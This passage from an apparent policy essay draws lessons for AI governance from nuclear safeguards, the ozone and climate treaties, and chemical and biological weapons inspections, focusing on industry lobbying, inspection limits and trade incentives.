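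Another explanation puts more blame on the American terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A fairer offer, such as a halt to American bomb production during the talks, would have tested whether the terms or Stalin's intentions were the main obstacle, but the United States never made one. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. If they are right, its failure is weak evidence of what two governments could achieve if both wanted an agreement.

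### Restraining everyone else

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the nuclear powers would give uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a member. It could inspect reactors and help countries build them, but it did not own the world's mines and plants, as the authority proposed in 1946 would have.

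The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went further, allowing only five countries to keep nuclear weapons. Countries without them promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that those five would negotiate in good faith on disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

Concern about relative gains was a much smaller obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If stopping a third country from getting the bomb is worth 1 to each superpower, the gap between them stays the same, so each is better off by 1 regardless of how much weight, k, it gives to that gap. Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb, and Washington did not want its allies to build their own arsenals either. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other.

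The Non-Proliferation Treaty placed stricter limits on countries without nuclear weapons than on those that already had them, and India refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory. The American Atoms for Peace program had already spread some of the knowledge that the treaty was supposed to contain. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water.

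### Trade secrets and "strategic points"

By the late 1960s, companies in West Germany and Japan were building reactors and hoped to export them. They feared that foreign inspectors would expose their trade secrets. They also complained that the treaty exempted their American and British competitors from inspection, which could help those competitors win orders. President Johnson tried to meet this objection in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer.

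The companies' concerns also influenced the inspection rules. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), the IAEA's board approved a model safeguards agreement in 1971. Under the agreement, routine inspections would normally cover only "strategic points" in a plant, which the agency and the government would choose together. An article published by the IAEA presented this as a guarantee against undue interference in industry and research.

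Inspectors could measure the material entering and leaving a plant, seal containers and compare the results with the company's accounts, without studying everything in between. This protected trade secrets, but it depended on accurate measurement. If a plant handled 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors could measure it only to within 1 per cent, up to 10 kilograms could disappear unnoticed, which is more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

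The system was also poor at detecting secret facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gave inspectors wider access, but countries could choose whether to sign it.

The 1971 compromise is hard to call regulatory capture. Companies had a legitimate interest in protecting their secrets, and their governments had other reasons to dislike the treaty, which gave them a lower status than Britain and France. The limits on inspectors also made the treaty easier to ratify, and West Germany did so in 1975 and Japan in 1976. At most this was what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the public was still better off with the treaty. Outsiders could not easily judge this, because an American study of the negotiations, completed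 in 1984, stayed secret until 1996.

### Competing for reactor sales

Commercial competition was a greater danger to the treaty, because a supplier that demanded strict safeguards could lose a sale to one that did not. After India's test, the United States proposed a conference of nuclear exporters, but in November 1974 France was not yet ready to answer, according to U.S. Embassy Paris' *French Views on Coordination of Nuclear Export Policy* (1974).

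West Germany was meanwhile preparing to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy* lists conditions the United States wanted, including more control for the supplier over when Brazil built the most sensitive plants. West Germany signed the deal in June 1975. American officials had reason to worry about proliferation, but American companies also wanted Brazil's business, so the Germans could suspect a commercial motive for the conditions.

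The exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London that year and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Suppliers Conference* (1975) describes a dispute over whether buyers should have to accept safeguards on their whole nuclear industry or only on what they imported. The group's first guidelines, published in 1978, required safeguards on exports of listed goods. Members did not make safeguards on a buyer's whole industry a general condition of sale until 1992. The United States had found it easier to agree on this issue with the Soviet Union than with some of its own allies, whose companies stood to lose sales.

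### Uranium and AI chips

Many proposals for governing AI treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material. The comparison works better for some features than for others:

| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Uranium ore is fairly widespread, but few countries can enrich it | A few factories make the most advanced chips |
| Visible facilities | Early enrichment plants were enormous; later ones are much smaller | Large data centres are easy to see; small groups of chips are not |
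| Private ownership | Governments at first, companies later | Mostly companies from the start |
| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine and research | Uses in almost every industry |
| Speed of change | The amount of material needed for a bomb has changed slowly | The compute needed for a given ability falls quickly |

The best argument for comparing AI with nuclear energy is that both depend on scarce physical inputs. Chesterman, who proposed an IAEA for AI, concedes that nuclear energy involves well-defined techniques and specific materials, unlike AI in general, but advanced chips are specific too. According to Hatz's review, Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips rather than data or algorithms, but admit that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that published model weights have no real nuclear equivalent. Anyone who downloads a model can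 copy it endlessly, which a thief can't do with plutonium.

Nuclear plants also became harder to find, so they differ less from AI in visibility than they first appear to. Modern centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that the wartime method needed, so a country can hide an enrichment plant underground. Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, thinks checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if the checks focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

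The safeguards talks around 1970 are a better guide to AI than the Baruch Plan because much of the nuclear industry was by then privately owned, as AI is now. AI companies would probably demand limits like the "strategic points" to which nuclear inspectors' routine access was restricted, so that inspectors could count chips and read power meters but not copy a model. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme shows the risk of limiting inspectors to sites that a government has declared.

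Civilian uses and rapid progress are harder to manage in AI than in nuclear energy. Most countries can run nuclear power stations without enriching their own uranium, so the IAEA can give special attention to a small number of dangerous plants, whereas the same AI chips can serve a hospital or train a dangerous model. Faster progress also forces negotiators to keep lowering any limit based on compute, while nuclear inspectors have used much the same threshold quantities of nuclear material for decades. One advantage for AI governance is that a secret stock of chips would gradually lose its value, because chips become outdated within years, while plutonium remains usable for far longer.

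Zaidi and Dafoe raise the more basic objection that more capable AI has no obvious point at which it would stop being useful, whereas extra bombs add little to a country's security once it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. If AI has no such point, the United States and China may never reach the kind of stalemate that Boudreaux and colleagues think made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. Hendrycks and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, suggest that each side's ability to sabotage the other's data centres could create a stalemate, but nobody knows whether governments would find that threat credible.

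Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not justify copying nuclear institutions, because if similarities and differences both count in favour of the comparison, no evidence could count against it.

The treaty's central bargain may also be harder to repeat for AI. Neither superpower was giving nuclear weapons to other countries in 1968, but Chinese companies now publish capable models for anyone to download, and the United States and China are competing to sell AI infrastructure abroad. If they restricted third parties' access to AI, both would lose customers, and China would lose one of its main ways of winning influence.

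## Ozone and climate: why industry backed one treaty and fought another

Nuclear exporters disliked strict rules partly because they stood to lose sales. The American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), yet it supported the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which cut CFC production. Ten years later, a coalition of coal, power, oil and car companies fought the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and the United States never joined it.

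### How DuPont changed sides

Manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, clean electronics and make insulating foam. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). In 1974 two chemists in California suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if "credible research" showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it helped pay for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

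The United States soon banned most CFC aerosols anyway. European governments did not follow, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on other uses. To resist them, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and users. The Reagan administration had little interest in new limits, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

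In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Alliance endorsed international limits in September 1986, and DuPont followed. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

| | 1980 | 1986 | March 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Forecast of 16 per cent ozone loss | Antarctic hole, cause disputed | Chlorine linked to the hole; losses measured over the northern hemisphere |
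| Substitutes | Known, but too toxic or too expensive | Available within about five years, industry said | In development |
| American law | EPA proposed wider limits | EPA said only an 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine building up | Faster cuts expected |
| DuPont's position | Opposed limits | Supported international limits | Announced a phase-out |

DuPont said it had followed the science, and one executive testified that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the company had already turned towards substitutes in 1986. DuPont's scientists did find that year that growing production would damage the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested, but the company still said in 1987 that current emissions posed no imminent hazard. Science explains the speed of the 1988 decision better than it explains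 the earlier turn towards substitutes.

DuPont also expected to make money. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them. Customers would not pay those prices while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. However, this was already true in 1980, when DuPont was organising the opposition. The prospect of profit made it easier for DuPont to change its position, but it can't explain why the company waited six years.

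*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s. That is four decades too early to support the popular account that DuPont backed the ozone treaty because its patents were running out.

The biggest change between 1980 and 1986 was that industry became less likely to defeat new American rules. After the discovery of the ozone hole, DuPont's environmental manager and the Alliance's director both thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. A law that bound only American companies could have affected them as the aerosol ban had, whereas a treaty would also bind European competitors such as ICI. DuPont would support a treaty only if American officials ensured that it gave those competitors no advantage. It also preferred the treaty's slower timetable to the one the EPA wanted.

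The best explanation therefore combines all three causes. The ozone hole made a law likely, the prospect of that law made a treaty attractive to industry, and the substitutes made the treaty tolerable. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on interviews with DuPont officials, who would have had reason to emphasise the science, so their account is more convincing where it contradicts what those officials said.

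DuPont's influence does not meet the definition of regulatory capture, because the treaty served the public interest. But the large chemical companies avoided any requirement to license their technology, and small producers in poorer countries lost out. DuPont also gained less than it expected. Congress taxed its windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions.

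### What made joining the Montreal Protocol pay

The original treaty, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), took effect on 1 January 1989. It froze each member's consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten more years. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and create a fund to help poorer countries comply.

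Members also had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year, and later imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. From 1993, CFCs exported to a non-member counted towards the exporter's own consumption limit, so each sale left less for customers at home. For example, a country that produced 100 tonnes and sold 10 to a non-member would have to count all 100 as its own consumption, instead of 90.

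The economist Scott Barrett argues that such restrictions can change the game that countries are playing. Suppose phasing out CFCs costs a country $100 million, but its own cuts bring its own people benefits worth only $20 million, because most of the protection goes to the rest of the world. Without trade restrictions, it does better by staying out whatever the others do. That is the prisoner's dilemma again. Now suppose that each member's trade restrictions would cost an outsider $4 million. If *c* is the cost of the cuts, *b* their benefit at home and *t* the trade lost per member, the country should join once the number of other members, *n*, satisfies:

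n > (c − b)/t

Here the tipping point is 80/4, or 20 members, and the country should join only if there are more than that. A prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination problem, in which countries need confidence that enough others will join. The treaty helped to supply that confidence because it could not take effect until at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it.

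Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to outsiders shrank as membership grew. India had been planning to expand its CFC production and at first resisted. It joined in 1992, after the fund was created, so it is hard to say whether the threat or the money mattered more. Every UN member eventually ratified the treaty, and the worldwide phase-out of CFCs was complete by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

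The trade restrictions may have mattered less in persuading the largest countries. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the expected benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential states had reason to act even alone. For those states, *b* was larger than *c*, so they needed no threat. But their membership could push the total past the tipping point for countries like India.

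### The campaign against Kyoto

In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition, partly to avoid compulsory cuts like those the chemical industry had just faced under the Montreal Protocol (Brulle, 2022, *Advocating inaction*). The coalition grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. On average, electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up nearly half of its membership, and oil and gas companies about 15 per cent.

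The coalition argued that the science was uncertain, that cuts would damage the economy, and that developing countries had to accept limits too. The first argument became hard to defend in December 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body, found "a discernible human influence on global climate". That same month, the coalition's scientists told it that virtually all the arguments of the best-known sceptics were wrong. The coalition still joined a public attack on Ben Santer, lead author of the panel's key chapter.

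On 25 July 1997 the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. *S. Res. 98* (1997) said the United States should not sign any climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions unless it also set limits for developing countries over the same period. It named China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea among the countries that the talks would exempt. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

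The coalition's chief executive, William O'Keefe, said it had worked with both sponsors to gather support and met members of Congress every week. Brulle concludes that this lobbying contributed to the result. It probably did, but a lobbyist has an interest in claiming credit for a victory. Labour also lobbied for the same position, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Lessons of Kyoto*. A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. Even with the support of the five absent senators, a treaty without limits for developing countries would have needed 62 of the senators who voted for the resolution to change their minds. Lobbying would have had to be extraordinarily effective to account for all 62 votes. The coalition and its allies launched their $13 million advertising campaign ("It's not global and it won't work") in September, after the vote.

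Governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol that December. According to a U.S. State Department cable, developed countries accepted an overall emissions cut of about 5.2 per cent below 1990 levels, including cuts of 8 per cent for the EU, 7 per cent for the United States and 6 per cent for Japan. The treaty set no limits for developing countries. President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate.

Kyoto also had no trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, make them comply and require deep cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. When the United States withdrew, Canada and Japan demanded more generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. Canada joined but missed its target. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level,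 but by 2005 they were about 25 per cent above it, excluding changes in land use.

Montreal's trade restrictions would have been hard to add to a climate treaty. A customs officer can stop a tank of CFCs, but almost every product takes some energy to make, and two identical steel beams may have caused very different emissions. Barrett doubts that governments would carry out restrictions harsh enough to work, because the restrictions would also hurt their own importers. If nobody believes the threat, *t* in the formula is zero.

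### What the State Department told industry

President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001. State Department talking points quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Doubtful on Timely Option to Climate Pact* gave as reasons that the treaty exempted many countries and would seriously harm the economy. The Senate had raised the same two objections in 1997.

Another document suggests that industry had helped to persuade the president. On 21 June 2001 Under Secretary of State Paula Dobriansky was due to meet the Global Climate Coalition. Her briefing, published in Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting*, proposed telling its members that "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." Other briefing papers thanked executives of the oil company ExxonMobil for their "active involvement" in climate policy, according to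 a Guardian report reprinted in the Taipei Times (2005).

This is unusually direct evidence, since officials rarely write down that a lobby changed a president's mind. But officials also flatter their guests, and the briefing came from the State Department, not from anyone who had watched Bush decide. The treaty had no realistic chance in the Senate in any case. A question in the same briefing, about which international alternatives to Kyoto the coalition would support, may be more revealing. In Putnam's terms, the administration was asking an interest group to help define the American win-set (the range of agreements the country could ratify) before proposing anything to other governments.

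### Why the argument about China had two kinds of supporter

Some senators reasonably worried about American jobs. If Kyoto raised energy costs in Ohio but not in China, some factories might move to China and keep polluting there, which economists call leakage. According to the resolution, developing countries' emissions were expected to overtake those of rich countries as early as 2015, and China alone passed the United States in about 2006.

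Coal and power companies could use the same complaint to prevent any treaty. At the 1992 Rio conference, the Global Climate Coalition had already demanded that developing countries cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle argues that it did so because it knew developing countries would refuse. By demanding a broader treaty, the coalition could prevent any agreement without appearing to oppose climate protection.

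The two groups probably differed in whether they would have accepted limits if China had accepted them too. Senator Robert Byrd, whose state of West Virginia mined a lot of coal, said in a statement printed in the Congressional Record that the planned treaty could hurt American industry while failing to address "a looming threat to the global environment". The coalition denied that the threat was well established and said cuts would cost too much whoever else made them, so it would probably still have objected if China had agreed.

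The Montreal Protocol had also given developing countries easier terms, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0. But those terms were a delay and a cap rather than an open-ended exemption, and a factory that moved to a non-member country would lose most of its customers. Under Kyoto, China could expand its industry without limit and remain a member. Warnings that AI regulation will let China win draw on both the jobs complaint and the companies' interest, so the same question applies to the people who make them.

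### Demanding more evidence

Both industries asked governments to wait for better science. DuPont later explained in a position statement that it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual and thought there was time to do the research first. The Global Climate Coalition told the State Department there was no need to rush into controls, according to the Climate Investigations Center's *U.S. Policymakers Want Input*.

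DuPont's request looked reasonable for a while, because reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the forecast of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. A complete ban in 1980 would have seemed hasty by 1983, though it would have seemed wise by 1988. DuPont had also said in advance what kind of evidence would change its mind, although it reserved the right to judge what was "credible" and "significant", much as AI companies now do in their safety frameworks. The coalition kept demanding evidence after its own scientists had told it that the main question was settled.

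Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demands for evidence can delay AI regulation in the same way. They quote Governor Newsom, who called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed California's SB 1047, and compare similar statements about AI with those of a cancer doctor on tobacco in 1965 and a climate sceptic in 1990. They also found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors.

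Similar wording does not prove similar motives, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who makes this argument as one group. Their historical examples are also cases in which the danger turned out to be real. Waiting would look wiser if they had included cases in which fears faded as better evidence arrived.

Their stronger point is that companies hold much of the missing evidence. They separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers go about it, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone the first kind of rule but is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner.

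Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a type of model is dangerous. A ban would cost $10 billion and prevent $40 billion of harm if the danger is real. Banning it now has an expected benefit of $8 billion, which is less than the cost. If reporting rules costing $0.5 billion would show in time whether the danger was real, the government could ban the model only if it was. The expected gain would be 0.2 × (40 − 10) − 0.5, or $5.5 billion. Opponents of early regulation would therefore be wrong to reject the reporting rules, even though they would be right about an immediate ban.

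The venture capitalist Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants governments to understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems before they write new rules. A rule based on weak evidence can burden useful products, miss the real danger and make legislators reluctant to try again. But that argument is much weaker against a rule whose main purpose is to find out what the risk is. Waiting is also more dangerous when the harm is hard to undo, as it is with CFCs, which stay in the atmosphere for decades, and with published AI models, which nobody can recall.

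### Which conditions AI companies meet

DuPont's change of position depended on conditions that coal companies never faced. AI companies meet some of them.

| Condition | DuPont, 1986 | Coal companies, 1997 | Leading AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict law at home looks likely | Yes | No | Partly |
| They can profit from a replacement | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| They can survive without the restricted product | Yes | No | Google and Microsoft more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic |
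| The agreement would bind foreign competitors | Yes | No | Not yet |

California and New York already regulate the largest AI developers, and Congress may follow. DuPont's experience suggests that companies will take an international agreement more seriously if they expect to face a strict national law without one. A federal law that overrode these state laws and put little in their place would remove that pressure.

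A bigger difference is that AI companies have no replacement product. Limits on CFCs gave DuPont a new product to sell at a higher price, but a limit on AI capabilities mostly leaves a company with a less capable product. Companies with better security or testing could gain customers if the law required both, but they would gain much less than DuPont did. Free models from abroad would also undercut these companies, as cheap CFCs once undercut the substitutes. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for limits anyway, but without a commercial reason like DuPont's, they may find it harder to keep supporting limits once those limits become expensive.

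Trade restrictions are more promising, because a few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supplied advanced chips only to countries that accepted common safety rules, most other countries would probably find it worthwhile to join. China is the exception, because it makes some of its own chips and already faces restrictions on the rest, so threatening to cut it off would change little.

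Under the Montreal Protocol's *Article 4* (UNEP), members could allow imports from a country that had not joined if it fully complied with the limits and supplied data to show it. This gave outsiders a reason to change their behaviour, since doing so could end the trade restrictions against them. Washington has not offered China a similar way to get advanced chips by accepting limits on AI.

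## Chemical and biological weapons: inspections accepted and refused

A treaty on chemical or biological weapons has to cover ordinary factories, because the equipment that makes pesticides or vaccines can also make weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol, or supplementary agreement, that would have added them. The American chemical industry had supported inspections of its plants, but the drug industry opposed most of the proposed checks on its own.

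### How chemical companies came to accept inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention can't ban every ingredient of a chemical weapon. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a single reaction turns it into mustard agent. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Companies declare production above certain amounts, and inspectors visit some of the plants to check. A government that suspects another of cheating can also demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in that country.

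The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) recounts that part of the chemical industry lobbied successfully against Senate approval of an earlier treaty, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. Chemical companies later learned from public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam how much military work could damage their reputation. By 1978, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) began supporting a ban, the industry no longer made chemical weapons, so it had no sales to lose. The CMA also expected to get a better treaty by helping to write it.

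The companies mainly feared losing trade secrets. In 1989 Will Carpenter, who led the CMA's work on the treaty, said a good one would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". The negotiators responded with managed access, in which the inspectors and their hosts negotiate what the inspectors may see. Tucker (1998) explains in *Strengthening the BWC* that managers can turn off computers, lock up documents, cover sensitive equipment with cloth and specify where inspectors may take samples. In return, the hosts must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. For instance, a company that covers a reactor because its design is secret could offer a sample from the pipe leaving it.

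The CMA repeatedly tested the draft procedures in what its president, Fred Webber, called "live-fire tests". Webber told senators in 1997 that Carpenter was now comfortable with the treaty, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The final text also limits most routine inspections of commercial plants to between 24 and 96 hours.

At one point the industry wanted more inspections than the US government did. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of a wide range of chemical plants worldwide. This would have spread the burden, because most plants making the listed chemicals were in Western countries. American officials liked the idea at first, but then realised it would expose some highly sensitive military sites and got the coverage narrowed.

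Trade penalties gave the companies another reason to support the treaty. Three years after it took effect, members would have to stop trading the chemicals on its second schedule, including thiodiglycol, with countries that had not joined. Webber first estimated that this would threaten $600 million a year of American exports, then corrected himself to say that the figure included imports. Even $600 million was only about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in exports. The penalties also can't explain why the CMA began supporting a ban in 1978, long before anyone had agreed on them. They probably mattered more in 1997, when other countries were about to apply them whether or not the United States joined.

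### The Senate vote of 1997

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect (Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*). The Chemical Manufacturers Association had testified for the treaty four times before April, and executives of about forty companies signed a letter supporting it to the majority leader, Trent Lott.

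Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that the CMA represented 191 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had argued that big companies' skill in dealing with bureaucracies works as a barrier to smaller competitors. That was Stigler's argument, but it fits this treaty poorly, because the companies that lobbied for the treaty had accepted most of the burden themselves. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 sites to file declarations, and more than 90 per cent of them would only have to fill in a three-page form. About 200 sites faced both reports and inspections, and most of those belonged to CMA members.

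Tucker calls the CMA's endorsement crucial. This is more believable than similar claims about the Senate's vote on Kyoto, because the margin was small. The treaty needed 67 votes and got 74, so it would have failed if eight supporters had changed their minds. The endorsement also deprived opponents of the argument that the treaty would ruin the companies it regulated. The industry's support may have been necessary, but it was not enough by itself. Former presidents Bush and Ford also appealed for ratification, and Clinton (1997, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*) announced that the White House had agreed to require warrants for any involuntary search of an American business.

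Opponents' best technical objection came from Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. In a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant, samples taken outside the building had revealed classified details of the fuel and how the plant made it, so covering the equipment inside would not have helped. The early record was more reassuring. Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, testified in September 2000 that international inspectors and monitors had carried out 270 visits and tours of duty at American military sites without any known disclosure of sensitive information (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Biological Weapon Convention*, 2001). However, those sites had professional security staff, and any undetected spying would not have been counted.

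### What the drug companies would accept

Negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention began in Geneva in 1995. The following year, the trade association Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) said it would accept challenge inspections if access was managed and the company decided what was secret. It opposed routine visits, which it thought were unlikely to catch anyone and likely to cost companies money, expose their secrets and damage their reputations.

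Drug companies had more to lose from a leak than chemical companies did. Tucker reports an estimate that the DNA sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin were worth more than $1 billion. If each inspection had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a company's most valuable secret, the expected loss per inspection would be $10,000 for a secret worth $10 million and $1 million for one worth $1 billion. A company might accept an expected loss of $10,000 for the sake of its reputation.

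PhRMA also wanted challenge inspections to be hard to start. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. PhRMA wanted an inspection to go ahead only if three-quarters voted in favour. In a council of 20, a government seeking an inspection would need 15 votes under PhRMA's rule, but under the convention it would need only six members to refuse to block the inspection.

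The drug industry also had worse experiences with its own government than the chemical industry did. American diplomats had consulted the Chemical Manufacturers Association since 1978, but the White House left out the drug industry's association, PhRMA, when it drew up a new negotiating position in January 1998. In 1994, Russian inspectors had visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement with the United States and Britain. The State Department handled the visit badly, and companies became more wary of foreign inspectors.

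| Check | PhRMA | Clinton administration, 1998 | Bush administration, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual declarations | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected with the whole draft |
| Random visits | Opposed | Opposed | Rejected with the whole draft |
| Visits to clarify a declaration | Opposed | Proposed | Rejected with the whole draft |
| Challenge inspections | If three-quarters of the council agreed | If a simple majority agreed | Rejected with the whole draft |

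The Clinton administration agreed with PhRMA about random visits but overruled it on clarification visits. Seachrist reports that PhRMA and two other associations wrote to senior officials in July 1998 asking them to withdraw the proposal for clarification visits. They got no answer for six weeks, and the American delegation then put the proposal forward anyway. This suggests that the industry had not captured the government's policy.

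By August 2000 PhRMA had moved closer to the protocol's supporters. In *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues endorsed declarations, challenge investigations and managed access, but still disagreed about other visits. They wanted American law to let each plant's managers, not government officials, decide what inspectors could see.

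### Why Washington rejected the protocol

On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley told the negotiators in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft, and that no changes would make it acceptable. In his speech, reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he mentioned the risk to companies' confidential information but gave more attention to whether inspections could work at all.

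Biological weapons are much easier to hide than chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of sarin, but a few kilograms of dried anthrax could make an effective weapon. Tucker writes that a 50-litre fermenter, which fits in an ordinary room, could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. A plant that makes dangerous material may also be legal. A maker of botulinum vaccine has to produce a large quantity of the toxin and neutralises it only late in the process, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner meant to do with it.

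Mahley said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities. Sweden had proposed 50 random visits a year, ten in each region of the world. If one region declared 5,000 sites, each would be visited on average once every 500 years. If it declared only 100, the interval would fall to ten years, but a government planning to cheat would then use a site that wasn't on the list.

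Supporters thought this asked too much of inspections. Rosenberg (2001), in *Allergic Reaction*, argued that the protocol was meant to raise suspicions that intelligence agencies could then pursue. She cited a former CIA official, Douglas MacEachin, who thought a cheating government would prefer to hide its programme in a commercial plant, where nobody would question its purchases. He thought the prospect of a visit would push the programme into secret sites, where it was more likely to be exposed. Iraq offers some support for this view. UN inspectors there never found a filled germ weapon, but they found records of 17 tons of imported bacterial growth medium that Iraq could not account for.

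American officials also had biodefence secrets to protect. The United States ran the largest declared programme of defence against germ weapons, and the Pentagon worried that declarations and visits would reveal gaps in it. That September, reporters revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The project used only harmless bacteria, but it was awkward to explain because a foreign inspector might have taken it for a weapons plant. The project also supported Mahley's argument that such plants are easy to build and hard to find.

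The Soviet Union had done more than any other country to discredit the convention, by joining it and then secretly building an enormous weapons programme. In 1979, an accident at one of its military laboratories caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. When British and American experts visited suspect sites in the early 1990s, their hosts kept them out of important areas. This history was a good reason to want inspections, but it also made American officials doubt that they would work against a determined government. In Geneva, Russia opposed random visits and investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks.

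Industry deserves only part of the blame. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments had wanted weaker inspections for their own reasons, and in 2001 the government rejected even the declarations and challenge inspections that PhRMA accepted. Rosenberg, who had helped write the joint paper with PhRMA, accused officials of using companies' objections to hide concerns of their own. She noted that European drug companies, often parts of the same multinationals, had cooperated with governments that supported the protocol. If trade secrets had been the main obstacle, those companies would probably have resisted as hard as American ones.

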